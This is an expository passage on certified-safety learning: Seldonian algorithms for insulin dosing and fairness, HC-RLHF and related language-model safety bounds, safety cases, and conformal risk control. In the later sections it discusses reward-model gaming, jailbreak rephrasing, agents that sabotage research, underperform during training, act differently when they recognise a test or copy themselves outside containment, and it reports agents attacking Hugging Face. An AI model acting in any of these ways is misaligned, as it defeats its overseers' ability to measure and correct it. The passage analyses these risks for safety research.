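The standard method always returned a new policy. With little data, that policy often made low blood sugar more common, even though the method's objective penalised low values. Some of the new policies also scored worse than the starting policy on the objective itself. Thomas and colleagues plot the violation rate without giving exact figures, but they report that it had fallen to 5% or less after roughly 75 days of data.

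The certified algorithm also began to return policies frequently at around 75 days. Thomas and colleagues take this as evidence that the guarantee adds little delay once the standard method has become safe. The guarantee therefore protected the patient mainly before that point. Afterward, an uncertified policy would have been about as safe, though a doctor without a simulator could not have known when that point had come.

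For this patient and these ranges, any change that made low blood sugar rarer made high blood sugar more common, and average blood sugar rose slightly. A user who objects to this trade-off can change the constraint. When the researchers instead required that time with high blood sugar not increase, all 27 candidates either broke the constraint or did worse on the objective, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. With wider and worse starting ranges, the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar. Results were similar for all ten simulated adults, but with 32 trials per patient, even having no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 8.9%.

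Thomas and colleagues warn that neither algorithm is meant for direct use in clinical practice. A real dosing policy would have to account for physical activity and insulin from earlier injections, and might also adjust the insulin that patients take between meals. Medical researchers would have to choose the objective and the constraint, and then run more realistic simulations before any clinical trial.

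Collecting the data is also risky. The algorithm can learn only if the doses vary, so the patient has to spend one to five months on randomly drawn settings, some of which cause frequent low blood sugar, and the guarantee doesn't cover this period. The guarantee also compares the new policy only with that random mixture, which is an easier standard than a single well-chosen pair of settings.

### One decision per person

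Importance sampling works best when each record contains only one decision. In this setting, called a contextual bandit, the policy receives some facts about a person and takes one action, and only that action's result is recorded. If a bank's old policy approved at least one in ten applications of every kind, no approved loan can count as more than ten loans, however different the new policy is.

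Metevier, Giguere and colleagues introduced RobinHood, an algorithm for this setting, in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019). Like the Seldonian classifiers, it runs a safety test on held-back data. Users can impose several definitions of fairness at once or write their own. For example, they can limit how much the ratio of false negatives to false positives differs between women and men. Metevier and colleagues prove that the probability of RobinHood returning an unfair policy is no higher than the limit the user chose.

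Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, loan approvals and reoffending. The tutoring test used a user study and several custom definitions of fairness, the loan test used a public set of German credit records, and the reoffending test used data that ProPublica had released. They report that in all three, RobinHood found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms, including some that learn by trying actions as they go.

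NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019 and published a review that objected to the word "fair". The reviewer argued that the paper's real contribution is to ensure that a model has certain statistical properties, and that calling the results fair claims too much. The objection is right for any Seldonian algorithm, because the proof covers only the g that the user wrote. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) makes a more practical criticism, that RobinHood is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables. RobinHood searches for candidates with a black-box method, which tries out policies and compares their scores without using the gradient. Such searches become slow when a policy has many adjustable numbers.

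### What a prediction does to people later

ELF, the classifier that Weber and colleagues tested on foster-care records, constrains what happens to people after a prediction. In the researchers' lending example, the constraint is

g(θ) = τ − E[ I | applicant belongs to group A ],

where I is an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision and τ is the average for that group under the old classifier. A new classifier is acceptable if the group's savings are at least as high as before.

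To estimate E[I], ELF multiplies each recorded savings rate by the probability that the new classifier makes the recorded prediction, divided by the probability that the old one made it. If the old classifier predicted that an applicant would repay, and had a 0.4 probability of making that prediction while the new one has a 0.8 probability, her savings rate counts double. Unlike earlier methods for this problem, ELF doesn't require the bank to have a model of how loans affect savings.

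In the foster-care experiment, the old classifier was a logistic regression that used five facts about a person's education and work. The later outcome for each person was

I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × noise,

with different noise for Black and White people. Weber and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and reported results mainly for 0.9. ELF never returned a classifier that broke a constraint at any α. As α approached zero, the accuracy of the returned classifiers fell from 90% to 84%.

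The formula makes this an easy test of the idea. A positive prediction raises everyone's outcome by the same amount, whether or not the prediction is correct. On average, a new classifier therefore meets the constraint exactly when it makes at least as many positive predictions for each group as the old one did. Someone who knew the formula could have enforced the constraint without importance sampling. ELF didn't have the formula, so the experiment shows that it can find such a relationship in the data. In real lending, however, a loan helps an applicant who can repay it and may ruin one who can't, and the experiment gives little indication of how much data ELF would need to learn that.

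ELF also treats τ as exact, even though it measures τ from the same records. The insulin algorithm accounts for the uncertainty in such a measurement by putting a confidence bound on the old policy's result as well as the new one's.

To constrain savings after two years, the bank must wait two years for its data, and the economy may have changed by then. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the world stays the same, and that this assumption is less natural for ELF than for most learning algorithms.

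### Staying close to the old policy

Another way to avoid huge weights is to change the old policy only where the records support a change. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published a method in 2019 in which the new policy copies the old one wherever the records contain too few examples of an action, and can differ elsewhere. If doctors have given a high dose to 500 patients under 60 and to three patients over 80, the method could change how often the younger patients get the high dose but would leave the treatment of the oldest patients unchanged. Thomas and colleagues count this among the methods that protect against only one kind of harm, a drop in overall performance. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers extended this work to several objectives, so that the new policy is at least as good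 as the old one on each.

Zorzi and colleagues consider a machine that has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, such as a warehouse robot that shares the floor with robots from other manufacturers, some cautious and some reckless. The user supplies records of past interactions, lists of candidate policies for the robot and of ways the partners might behave, and the constraints. As in the insulin study, the algorithm divides δ among the candidates, tests each one and returns the best one that passes.

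The algorithm estimates performance in a new way. It first uses some of the records to build a model of which type each partner belongs to and how the environment responds to actions, and uses this model to predict how each candidate would perform. It then uses the remaining records, with importance weights, only to correct the model's errors. When the model is good, these errors are small, so even large weights add little noise. A poor model makes the estimate noisy, but it is still unbiased as long as the probabilities in the old policy are known. Researchers call such an estimator doubly robust.

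They tested the algorithm on three games:

| Game | Size | δ | Result of the certified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 10 states, 3 players, 200 steps | 0.15 | With the t-test, returned a policy in about 25% of runs from only 20 recorded games |
| Two-player blackjack | 8,192 combinations of state and action | 0.05 | Needed about 5,000 games to start returning policies; with 10,000 games, every policy it returned was acceptable |
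| Level-based foraging | over 31,000 combinations, 25 steps | 0.05 | Returned a policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 games |

In Chain World, a method that picked the best-looking candidate without testing it chose an unacceptable one in 10% to 25% of runs, and the certified algorithm never did. In blackjack, the certified algorithm occasionally returned an unacceptable policy when it used the t-test on very few records, but not when it used a capped bound like the 2015 one. In the foraging game, the untested method stopped choosing unacceptable policies at about 5,000 games, the same point at which the certified algorithm began to return policies consistently. The insulin study showed much the same pattern.

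Without the model, importance sampling rarely returned a policy in Chain World and never did in blackjack, even in a version designed to reduce noise. But using the model also limits the method, because Zorzi and colleagues had to solve it exactly for each candidate. That is feasible only in small worlds, and their attempts to approximate the solution with neural networks failed. In the two larger games they also cut off estimates outside a plausible range, which reduces noise but can bias the estimate, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those results. The guarantee also assumes that the partners don't change how they act when they meet the new policy, whereas a real robot or driver might well react to a bolder one.

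### When old records cannot certify a new policy

Importance sampling can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took. Suppose doctors always gave a low dose, which harmed 4% of patients, and the new policy would give half the patients a high dose, which harms 20%. The new policy's true rate of harm is 12%. But the records contain only low doses, and each is weighted by 0.5 because the new policy gives low doses half as often, so the estimate is 2%. The new policy appears to halve the harm because its most dangerous action contributes nothing to the estimate. When the weighted quantity is a benefit, the same omission makes the new policy look worse than it is, which is why the 2015 algorithm can tolerate it. A user can often detect the problem by checking the weights, which should average about 1 but here average 0.5.

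This problem is common because many policies are deterministic. A bank that rejects everyone with a credit score below 600 has no records of how such people handle a loan. Weber and colleagues therefore require the old classifier to give every prediction a nonzero probability, and they search only among classifiers for which this holds. To meet this requirement, the bank would have to approve some applicants below the cutoff at random and accept the losses.

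Unrecorded reasons for past decisions are harder to detect. Suppose that 20% of patients are robust, that doctors can see this but don't write it down, and that they give drug B to half of the robust patients and to nobody else. The drug is worse for everyone:

| Patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust (20%) | 95% | 90% |
| Others (80%) | 70% | 50% |

In the records, 74% of patients recovered overall, including 90% of those on B and 73% of those on A. Someone who sees only that doctors chose B for 10% of patients would estimate that a policy giving B to a random half would raise recovery to 81%. The policy would actually lower recovery to about 67%. More records would make the wrong estimate look more certain, so with enough of them the new policy would pass its safety test almost every time. Checking the average weight would not reveal the error, because it is still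 1.

The insulin study avoids this because a computer drew the settings at random and recorded how it did so. ELF avoids it as long as the old predictions came from a classifier whose inputs are all in the records. ELF also requires that a given prediction have the same effect on a person whichever classifier makes it. This condition fails if, for example, loan officers trusted the old classifier but often overrule the new one.

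Finally, the method needs impractically many records when the series of decisions is long, even if the two policies are similar. Suppose the old policy chooses between two doses with equal probability before each meal, and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Over a month of three meals a day, the standard deviation of the weights is about 5.8, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 9,000 monthly records. Over a year, the same margin would require more than 10²¹ yearly records.

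Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each day as a separate record. That works if one day's insulin has no effect on the next day. But they note that repeated episodes of moderately low blood sugar gradually make people less able to notice the next one, an effect that single-day records can't show.

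## Guarantees for language models

A language model is also a decision policy, because it receives a prompt and chooses a response. Unlike the hospital with its dosing records, the developer can test a new model on thousands of held-back prompts before anyone relies on its answers, and so doesn't need importance weights to estimate its behaviour. But it is hard to measure how harmful each answer is. Training produces too many responses for people to read, so a second model has to score them.

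### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it further on examples of good responses. The result is the reference model. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. From their choices, a reward model learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), on the assumption that

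Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A response that scores 2 points higher should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A single score forces training to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and one that always complies will help people do dangerous things. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which learns from two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harm. The first set trains the reward model, and the second trains a cost model, whose score c(x, y) is higher for more harmful responses. Safe RLHF then looks for the model that solves

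maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL, subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where KL measures the distance from the reference model, β is the weight of that penalty, and τ is the limit on average harm. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight on harm, like the adaptive penalties described earlier. Like them, it has no safety test.

### HC-RLHF

In 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues extended the Seldonian inequality to language models with HC-RLHF, which added a test. The behavioural constraint is g(θ) = E[c(x, y)] − τ. As usual, the algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data and tests it on the rest.

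The candidate has to meet a deliberately pessimistic limit:

(average cost) + K(δ) × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ,

K(δ) = ρ₁ t(1−δ, B−1)/√B + ρ₂ t(1−δ, nₛ−1)/√nₛ.

B is the number of responses in one training step, nₛ is the number of records in the safety test, and each t comes from the standard table for Student's t-test. The first term accounts for the small sample in each training step, and the second is a prediction of the safety test's margin. The developers found that ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 2 balanced safety and helpfulness well.

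They used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test records. If B counts all 128 responses that their four processors handled at once, the first term is about 0.46 and the second about 0.04. The training target is therefore an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, although a candidate only 0.02 standard deviations below it would pass the test. This training margin is far more cautious than QNDLR's doubled margin.

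The pessimistic limit also makes training gain more from removing harmful responses than from making harmless ones even more harmless. With K = 0.5, a response two standard deviations more harmful than average is treated as three above average, and a response two standard deviations less harmful is treated as only one below.

In the safety test, the candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. Because it uses a t-test, HC-RLHF is a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the costs had a known range.

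The printed proof contains an error. It defines each measurement as the cost c(x, y), without subtracting τ, and accepts the candidate if the upper bound is at most zero. This is correct for τ = 0, but for τ = −12, a candidate with an average cost of −5 would pass easily even though it is 7 points over the limit. The test should use c(x, y) − τ, or compare the bound with τ. The software may not have this error, but anyone who implements the printed test with a negative τ will lose the guarantee.

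### What 30 successful trials show

The developers trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, which have roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The cost model rated between 97% and 99% of responses from the models trained with HC-RLHF as safe.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare responses to 100 unseen prompts. For the Llama models, it rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30, a gap that chance alone would be less likely to produce.

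In 30 runs on the smallest model, with 1,000 training records per run, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. The runs weren't fully independent, because each resampled the same data set. If they had been, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, barely below δ.

Every candidate in these trials also passed the safety test, so HC-RLHF would have had the same record without it. The trials are evidence that the pessimistic limit produces good candidates, but they do not show whether the test would reject a bad one.

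Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on the Llama model, using 72,000 training records and five limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest, −9 and −12. The developers ran each method only once per limit and acknowledge that this can't establish a failure rate for Safe RLHF.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of the guarantee. Safe RLHF aims for an average cost at or below the limit, so a small error can push the cost over the limit, while HC-RLHF aims well below it. A fairer test would give Safe RLHF a margin too, for instance by training it with a limit of −15 and checking the result against −12. Safe RLHF might then do as well as HC-RLHF, but a user would have to guess the margin and would still have no test of the result.

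### Certifying a learned harm score

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the cost model's average score, which can be low even when the responses are harmful. Suppose the cost model wrongly treats dangerous instructions as harmless if they begin with a warning. Reinforcement learning will then reward the language model for adding warnings instead of leaving out the instructions. The HC-RLHF paper describes the same problem for helpfulness, where continued training can raise the score while the quality of the responses falls.

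Held-back prompts don't solve this, however many there are, because the same cost model scores the answers to them.

The meaning of a zero cost is also unclear. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a cost model that added 5 to every score would fit them equally well. HC-RLHF trains its cost model with the comparison loss and drops some additional terms that Safe RLHF used, yet it treats zero as the point at which a response becomes harmful. Unless something else fixes that point, a user can't translate τ into a tolerable amount of harm. Even if zero is the right point, a model could meet a limit of zero on its average cost while half of its responses were harmful, if the costs were normally distributed. The models in the experiments did far better than their guarantee required.

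One remedy is to have people judge the answers in the final test. If they found no harmful answers among 230 chosen at random, the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.1 would put the harm rate below 1%. The judges would make mistakes too, and judging severe harms might require experts, but the result would be easy to interpret. The cost model could still guide the search for a candidate.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, an algorithm that offers high-confidence guarantees about a policy's performance when only human preferences are available and nobody can observe the true reward directly.

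### Harm that an average conceals

Even with a perfect cost model, a low average can hide severely harmful answers. If 99% of responses have a cost of −10 and 1% have a cost of 500, the average is −4.9, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and replace the average limit with a limit for every prompt. An especially harmless answer to a recipe question then can't make up for a dangerous answer about explosives. They report that their models were safer than those trained with strong competing methods, but penalising violations during training doesn't guarantee that none remain.

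*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost. Its method, RAD, sorts the new model's and the reference model's responses separately from least to most harmful, then compares the two lists position by position. Ideally the new model has a lower cost at every position. Users can give the most harmful positions more weight, for example by counting only the worst few per cent.

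They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses safe, 93% of Safe RLHF's, and between 88% and 97% of RAD's. Five of the seven weightings beat Safe RLHF, and the one that counts only the most harmful responses did best. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged that version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, more harmful in 24.9%, and equally harmful in the rest. The win rate varied by about 8 points between training runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. A weighting that rises steeply towards the worst responses did better on HarmBench, with 28.0% wins and 19.9% losses.

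RAD's constraint is weaker than its aim. It requires the improvements across all positions to total at least κ, which was 10 in the experiments, but it ignores any position where the new model is worse. With equal weights, a model that lowers the cost of 99% of responses by 11 points has a total of 10.89 and meets the constraint, however much worse the remaining 1% become. Chittepu and colleagues' bound on risk includes a term for such deteriorations, and they say this term typically approaches zero by the end of training. They observed this in training runs, and RAD has no held-out safety test to check it.

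The same problem occurs outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines standard reinforcement-learning tasks and finds policies whose average cost is within budget while the worst 10% of their episodes exceed it. On the two tasks where this was most severe, training with a stricter budget than the real one was one of the remedies that worked, and it didn't destroy performance. HC-RLHF's pessimistic limit might help in the same way. In the navigation tasks, however, safe episodes were either nearly useless or too rare for training to bring the worst episodes under control.

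HC-RLHF's guarantee also applies only if the prompts users send after release resemble those in the test. Its developers warn that harmful requests may become more common after release and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Low average harm over ordinary prompts offers little protection against an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request until one version works.

### Certificates for larger models and agents

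The safety test doesn't need more responses when a model is larger. Four thousand scored responses give the same margin, in standard deviations, for a model with three billion parameters as for one with three trillion. Training is the expensive step, so recent work mostly computes bounds for models that are already trained. Many of these bounds describe how often a model fails rather than certify that it is safe.

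*BEAVER* (2025) calculates, for each prompt, bounds on the probability that a model's answer violates a rule. These bounds hold with certainty, unlike an estimate from sampled answers. It then draws 300 prompts at random from a distribution of adversarial prompts and infers what share of that distribution is risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in its privacy test were risky for each of the five models. In the toxicity test, the lower bounds were 83% to 90% for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, but only 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The low figures don't show that the two Qwen3 models are safe, because the true share could be much higher than the lower bound.

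In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability of a harmful answer to one particular prompt. They use the exact binomial method and also search the tree of possible continuations for branches likely to lead to harm. The search improves the lower bound when harmful answers are very rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a thousand random samples will almost certainly contain none, so sampling can't show that the probability is above zero. Finding a harmful answer in the tree can show this, because the model assigns a known probability to every continuation. The search doesn't help with the upper bound, so establishing an upper bound of one in a million would still take about three million sampled answers for a single prompt.

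An upper bound on harm covers only the prompts in its chosen distribution, which can be very narrow. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a language for specifying what a certificate should cover. One example tests whether a model refuses to give harmful answers during a three-turn conversation, using 1,000 sampled conversations and 95% confidence. A model that never failed in this sample would have a certified failure rate below about 0.4%. But the example draws its questions from a network of seven, and each question must be linked to the previous one. Counting the paths gives only 22 possible sequences. The certificate could be valid, yet a developer could learn almost nothing from it about an eighth question. *Lumos* also describes a version that chooses the next question based on the model's last answer, which is closer to what an attacker does.

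Agents, which are language models that can use software tools, can also fail by choosing the wrong tool. Yeon and Chaudhary (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, study agents that pick tools from a public registry that anyone can add to. They repeatedly insert tools drawn from a fixed distribution, record whether the agent's choice meets the specification, and compute a high-confidence upper bound on how often it does. Under two kinds of attack, one that adds distracting tools and one that crowds the list of search results, the bound fell to about 20%, meaning the agents failed at least about 80% of the time.

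The best evidence that certificates for large models fail no more often than stated comes from tests on ordinary mistakes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) lets a model decline to answer and limits the errors it makes when it does answer. With δ = 0.1 and three kinds of bound, one in 261, one in 361 and one in 409 certified configurations exceeded the error limit on test data. This is stronger evidence than HC-RLHF's 30 trials, though many configurations share models and data. A certificate can't make a weak model accurate. On one task, a 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate could be certified at a 25% limit, and it answered everything once the limit was 30%. On a harder set of questions with an 80% error rate, no configuration could be certified at even a 20% limit.

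None of these bounds directly limits the chance that an agent does something irreversible during a task, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. To limit that chance, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a filter between the agent and its tools, built from logs of past states, actions and outcomes. The user chooses a ceiling on the probability that an unsafe outcome occurs before the task ends. The certificate covers every language model that acts through the filter, so a developer could replace the model without certifying the system again. This guarantee is closer to what a bank or hospital needs than a limit on an average score, but it depends on how well the logs represent the consequences of actions. For example, if no logged agent used a new payment tool, the logs alone can't show what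 using it would do.

### Safety cases

Developers of the most capable models have begun to use safety cases, a broader kind of assurance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. A statistical certificate assumes that the test prompts resemble those in use and that the score measures harm, whereas a safety case must also defend such assumptions with whatever evidence is available. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible", but said that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

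Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a statistical bound could fit into such an argument. They imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example with false results. The company trains the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the debate, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. The safety case makes four claims:

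1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

HC-RLHF and the certificates above provide the kind of evidence needed for the second and third claims. The fourth claim depends on what a single error can do. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes 100 errors. The company may find this acceptable if each error wastes at most a day of work. If one error could let the agent copy itself to computers outside the company, the same rate would be far too high. An average error rate also doesn't restrict which decisions go wrong, so an agent with harmful goals could behave well in 99,900 decisions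 and err deliberately in the 100 that matter most.

Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to low-stakes settings. If ρ is the most harm that one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions before further training can correct the agent, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. They try to keep it small by preventing one copy of the agent from running code and confining the other to an offline data centre. The confined copy works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report, after which the company resets the data centre. These measures limit the damage from an error but do not make errors less frequent.

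The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately hold back during training, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They say nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch. Using more test prompts wouldn't rule out deliberate holding back, because an agent that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, so its test results may not be a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

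Safety cases have since entered practice at a leading developer, OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, after its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training its most capable models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend, for instance, that developers set thresholds beyond which training must stop and track whether models recognise tests. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that they would be enough but thought that implementing them fully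 would be a very large improvement.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm.

Adding layers of protection helps less if the layers tend to fail together. If three layers each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. If the same trick defeats every layer, as many as one in a hundred could get through. Testing can't realistically confirm a rate as low as one in a million, so a developer has to argue that the failures are independent, using the design of the layers and the results of deliberate attempts to break them.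 OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its containment in this way. These attacks can reveal weaknesses to repair, but a failed attack doesn't provide a failure probability, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what a future model will try.

A safety case can cover dangers that no random sample represents, but reviewers have to judge how convincing it is, and they may disagree. A t-test is easier to check because anyone with the scored answers can recompute the bound. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An outsider would need access to the argument and the evidence behind it to challenge a decision.

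## Certifying a model after it has been trained

The safety test in a Seldonian algorithm treats the candidate as a finished model. The proof of its guarantee assumes only that the test records were not used to choose that model. The guarantee therefore also holds for a model that a hospital bought, or one it trained years ago, so the training algorithm may not need to provide it.

People can also adjust many finished models without retraining them. A tumour model typically gives each tumour a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital treats tumours that score above a chosen threshold as malignant. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers but more unnecessary operations. Since 2021, statisticians have developed several methods that use fresh data to choose such a setting and guarantee the result.

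### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, start from a model that someone has trained in any way at all. Their procedure then has four steps:

1. The user lists N settings and chooses a limit τ on the risk, which is the average harm, and a failure probability δ.
2. For each setting, the user computes a p-value from fresh records. This is the probability of seeing so little harm by luck if the setting's true risk were just above τ.
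3. Because several unsafe settings each have a chance to pass, the user lowers the p-value required for passing. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, requires p ≤ δ/N.
4. The user keeps every setting that passes. If none does, the procedure abstains, which corresponds to No Solution Found.

Suppose a hospital considers ten thresholds with τ = 5% and δ = 0.05, and has fresh records of 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign tumours. For a yes-or-no harm such as a missed cancer, the p-value after k misses is the binomial probability of k or fewer misses if the true miss rate were 5%. The results in the table are invented, but their p-values are exact.

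| Threshold | Cancers missed | Benign tumours labelled malignant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 420 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 300 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 230 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 180 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 150 | 0.0004 |
| 0.30 | 31 | 125 | 0.002 |
| 0.35 | 36 | 105 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 41 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 46 | 78 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 54 | 60 | 0.75 |

With ten settings, a p-value has to be at most 0.005, so the first six thresholds pass. With probability at least 95%, all the thresholds that pass have a true miss rate within the limit. The hospital can therefore choose any of them, even using the same records. It would probably choose 0.30, which has the fewest false alarms of the six.

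The correction lowers the number of allowed misses slowly as more settings are tested. A single setting passes with up to 38 misses, each of ten settings with up to 32, and each of 1,000 settings with up to 24. But the correction still prevents the hospital from using 0.35, which would have passed if tested alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing. Before looking at the fresh records, the hospital puts the settings in order, starting with the one it expects to be safest. It tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the example, it would keep every setting up to 0.35 and stop at 0.40. The hospital can keep an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds for any order chosen in advance, but a bad order can end the search early.

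Thomas and colleagues did something very similar in the insulin study, where they tested 27 ranges of settings on the same records and divided δ among the ranges. The main difference is that Learn then Test takes the model as given and searches only over its settings.

### When more caution always means less harm

Lowering the threshold cannot make the tumour model miss more cancers. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, had already used this property to avoid correcting for multiple settings. In their method, the model returns a set of answers instead of one. For a brain scan, the set might contain "stroke" and "tumour", and a doctor would test for both. Users can weight mistakes by severity. In one example, leaving out a stroke has a weight of 100, compared with 0.1 for leaving out a normal result.

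A single number controls how large the sets are. Larger sets leave out fewer correct answers, so the risk can only fall as the sets grow. The procedure picks the smallest size for which the upper confidence bound on the risk is below the limit at that size and every larger one. The true risk is then within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

This method never has to abstain, because it can always return the set of all possible diagnoses, which has no risk. That set is useless to a doctor, though, and a poor model leads to large sets where a Seldonian algorithm would return No Solution Found. The model can be trained on a different population, as long as the fresh records come from the population in which the hospital will use it. Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for harms on a bounded scale, because it adapts to how much the losses vary. For yes-or-no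 harms, they recommend the exact binomial bound.

Some risks don't fall steadily as a setting becomes stricter. Suppose the hospital wants to limit the share of operations performed on healthy people. At a threshold of 0.90 the model flags ten tumours, one of them benign, so the share is 10%. At 0.95 it flags only five, including the benign one, so the share rises to 20%. Learn then Test can handle this case because it tests each setting separately. It can also enforce limits on several risks at once.

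### Guarantees that hold on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, drop the failure probability δ. Their guarantee is

E[loss on the next case] ≤ τ,

where the average covers both the draw of the calibration records (the fresh data used to choose the setting) and the next case. For losses between 0 and 1, the method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

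(total loss on n records + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next tumour is missed. With 1,000 malignant tumours and a limit of 5%, this rule allows up to 49 misses, compared with 38 for a single setting under a high-probability guarantee. Based on the table above, the hospital could use a threshold of 0.45 and reduce false alarms from 105 to 78.

Under this rule, however, the hospital's own miss rate may well exceed 5%. If the threshold can be finely adjusted, about 48% of hospitals that follow the rule will exceed that limit. Across all hospitals that follow it, true miss rates will mostly lie between 3.7% and 6.4%, with an average just under 5%. With the high-probability method, only about 4% of hospitals would exceed the limit.

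An experiment with images of gut polyps shows the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 others for testing. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the share missed was above 10% in about 45% of the splits, though some of that spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

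An average guarantee makes sense for a hospital that recalibrates its threshold every month, since good months then compensate for bad ones.

Conformal risk control also needs a loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. The 2022 paper proves that without this property, its method can fail by almost any amount. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but often makes the method far too strict.

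Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, showed that the average risk stays close to the limit if the method is stable, meaning that adding or removing one record barely changes the risk of the setting it picks. The general bound is weak for small data sets. For ten settings and 1,000 records, it allows the average risk to exceed the target by 6.7 percentage points, more than the hospital's entire limit. Reducing this excess to one point takes about 55,000 records. Actual methods may be much more stable than the worst case. For example, Angelopoulos derives a tighter bound for a classifier that may decline to answer, and this bound is small when the classifier's confidence scores rank easy cases above hard ones.

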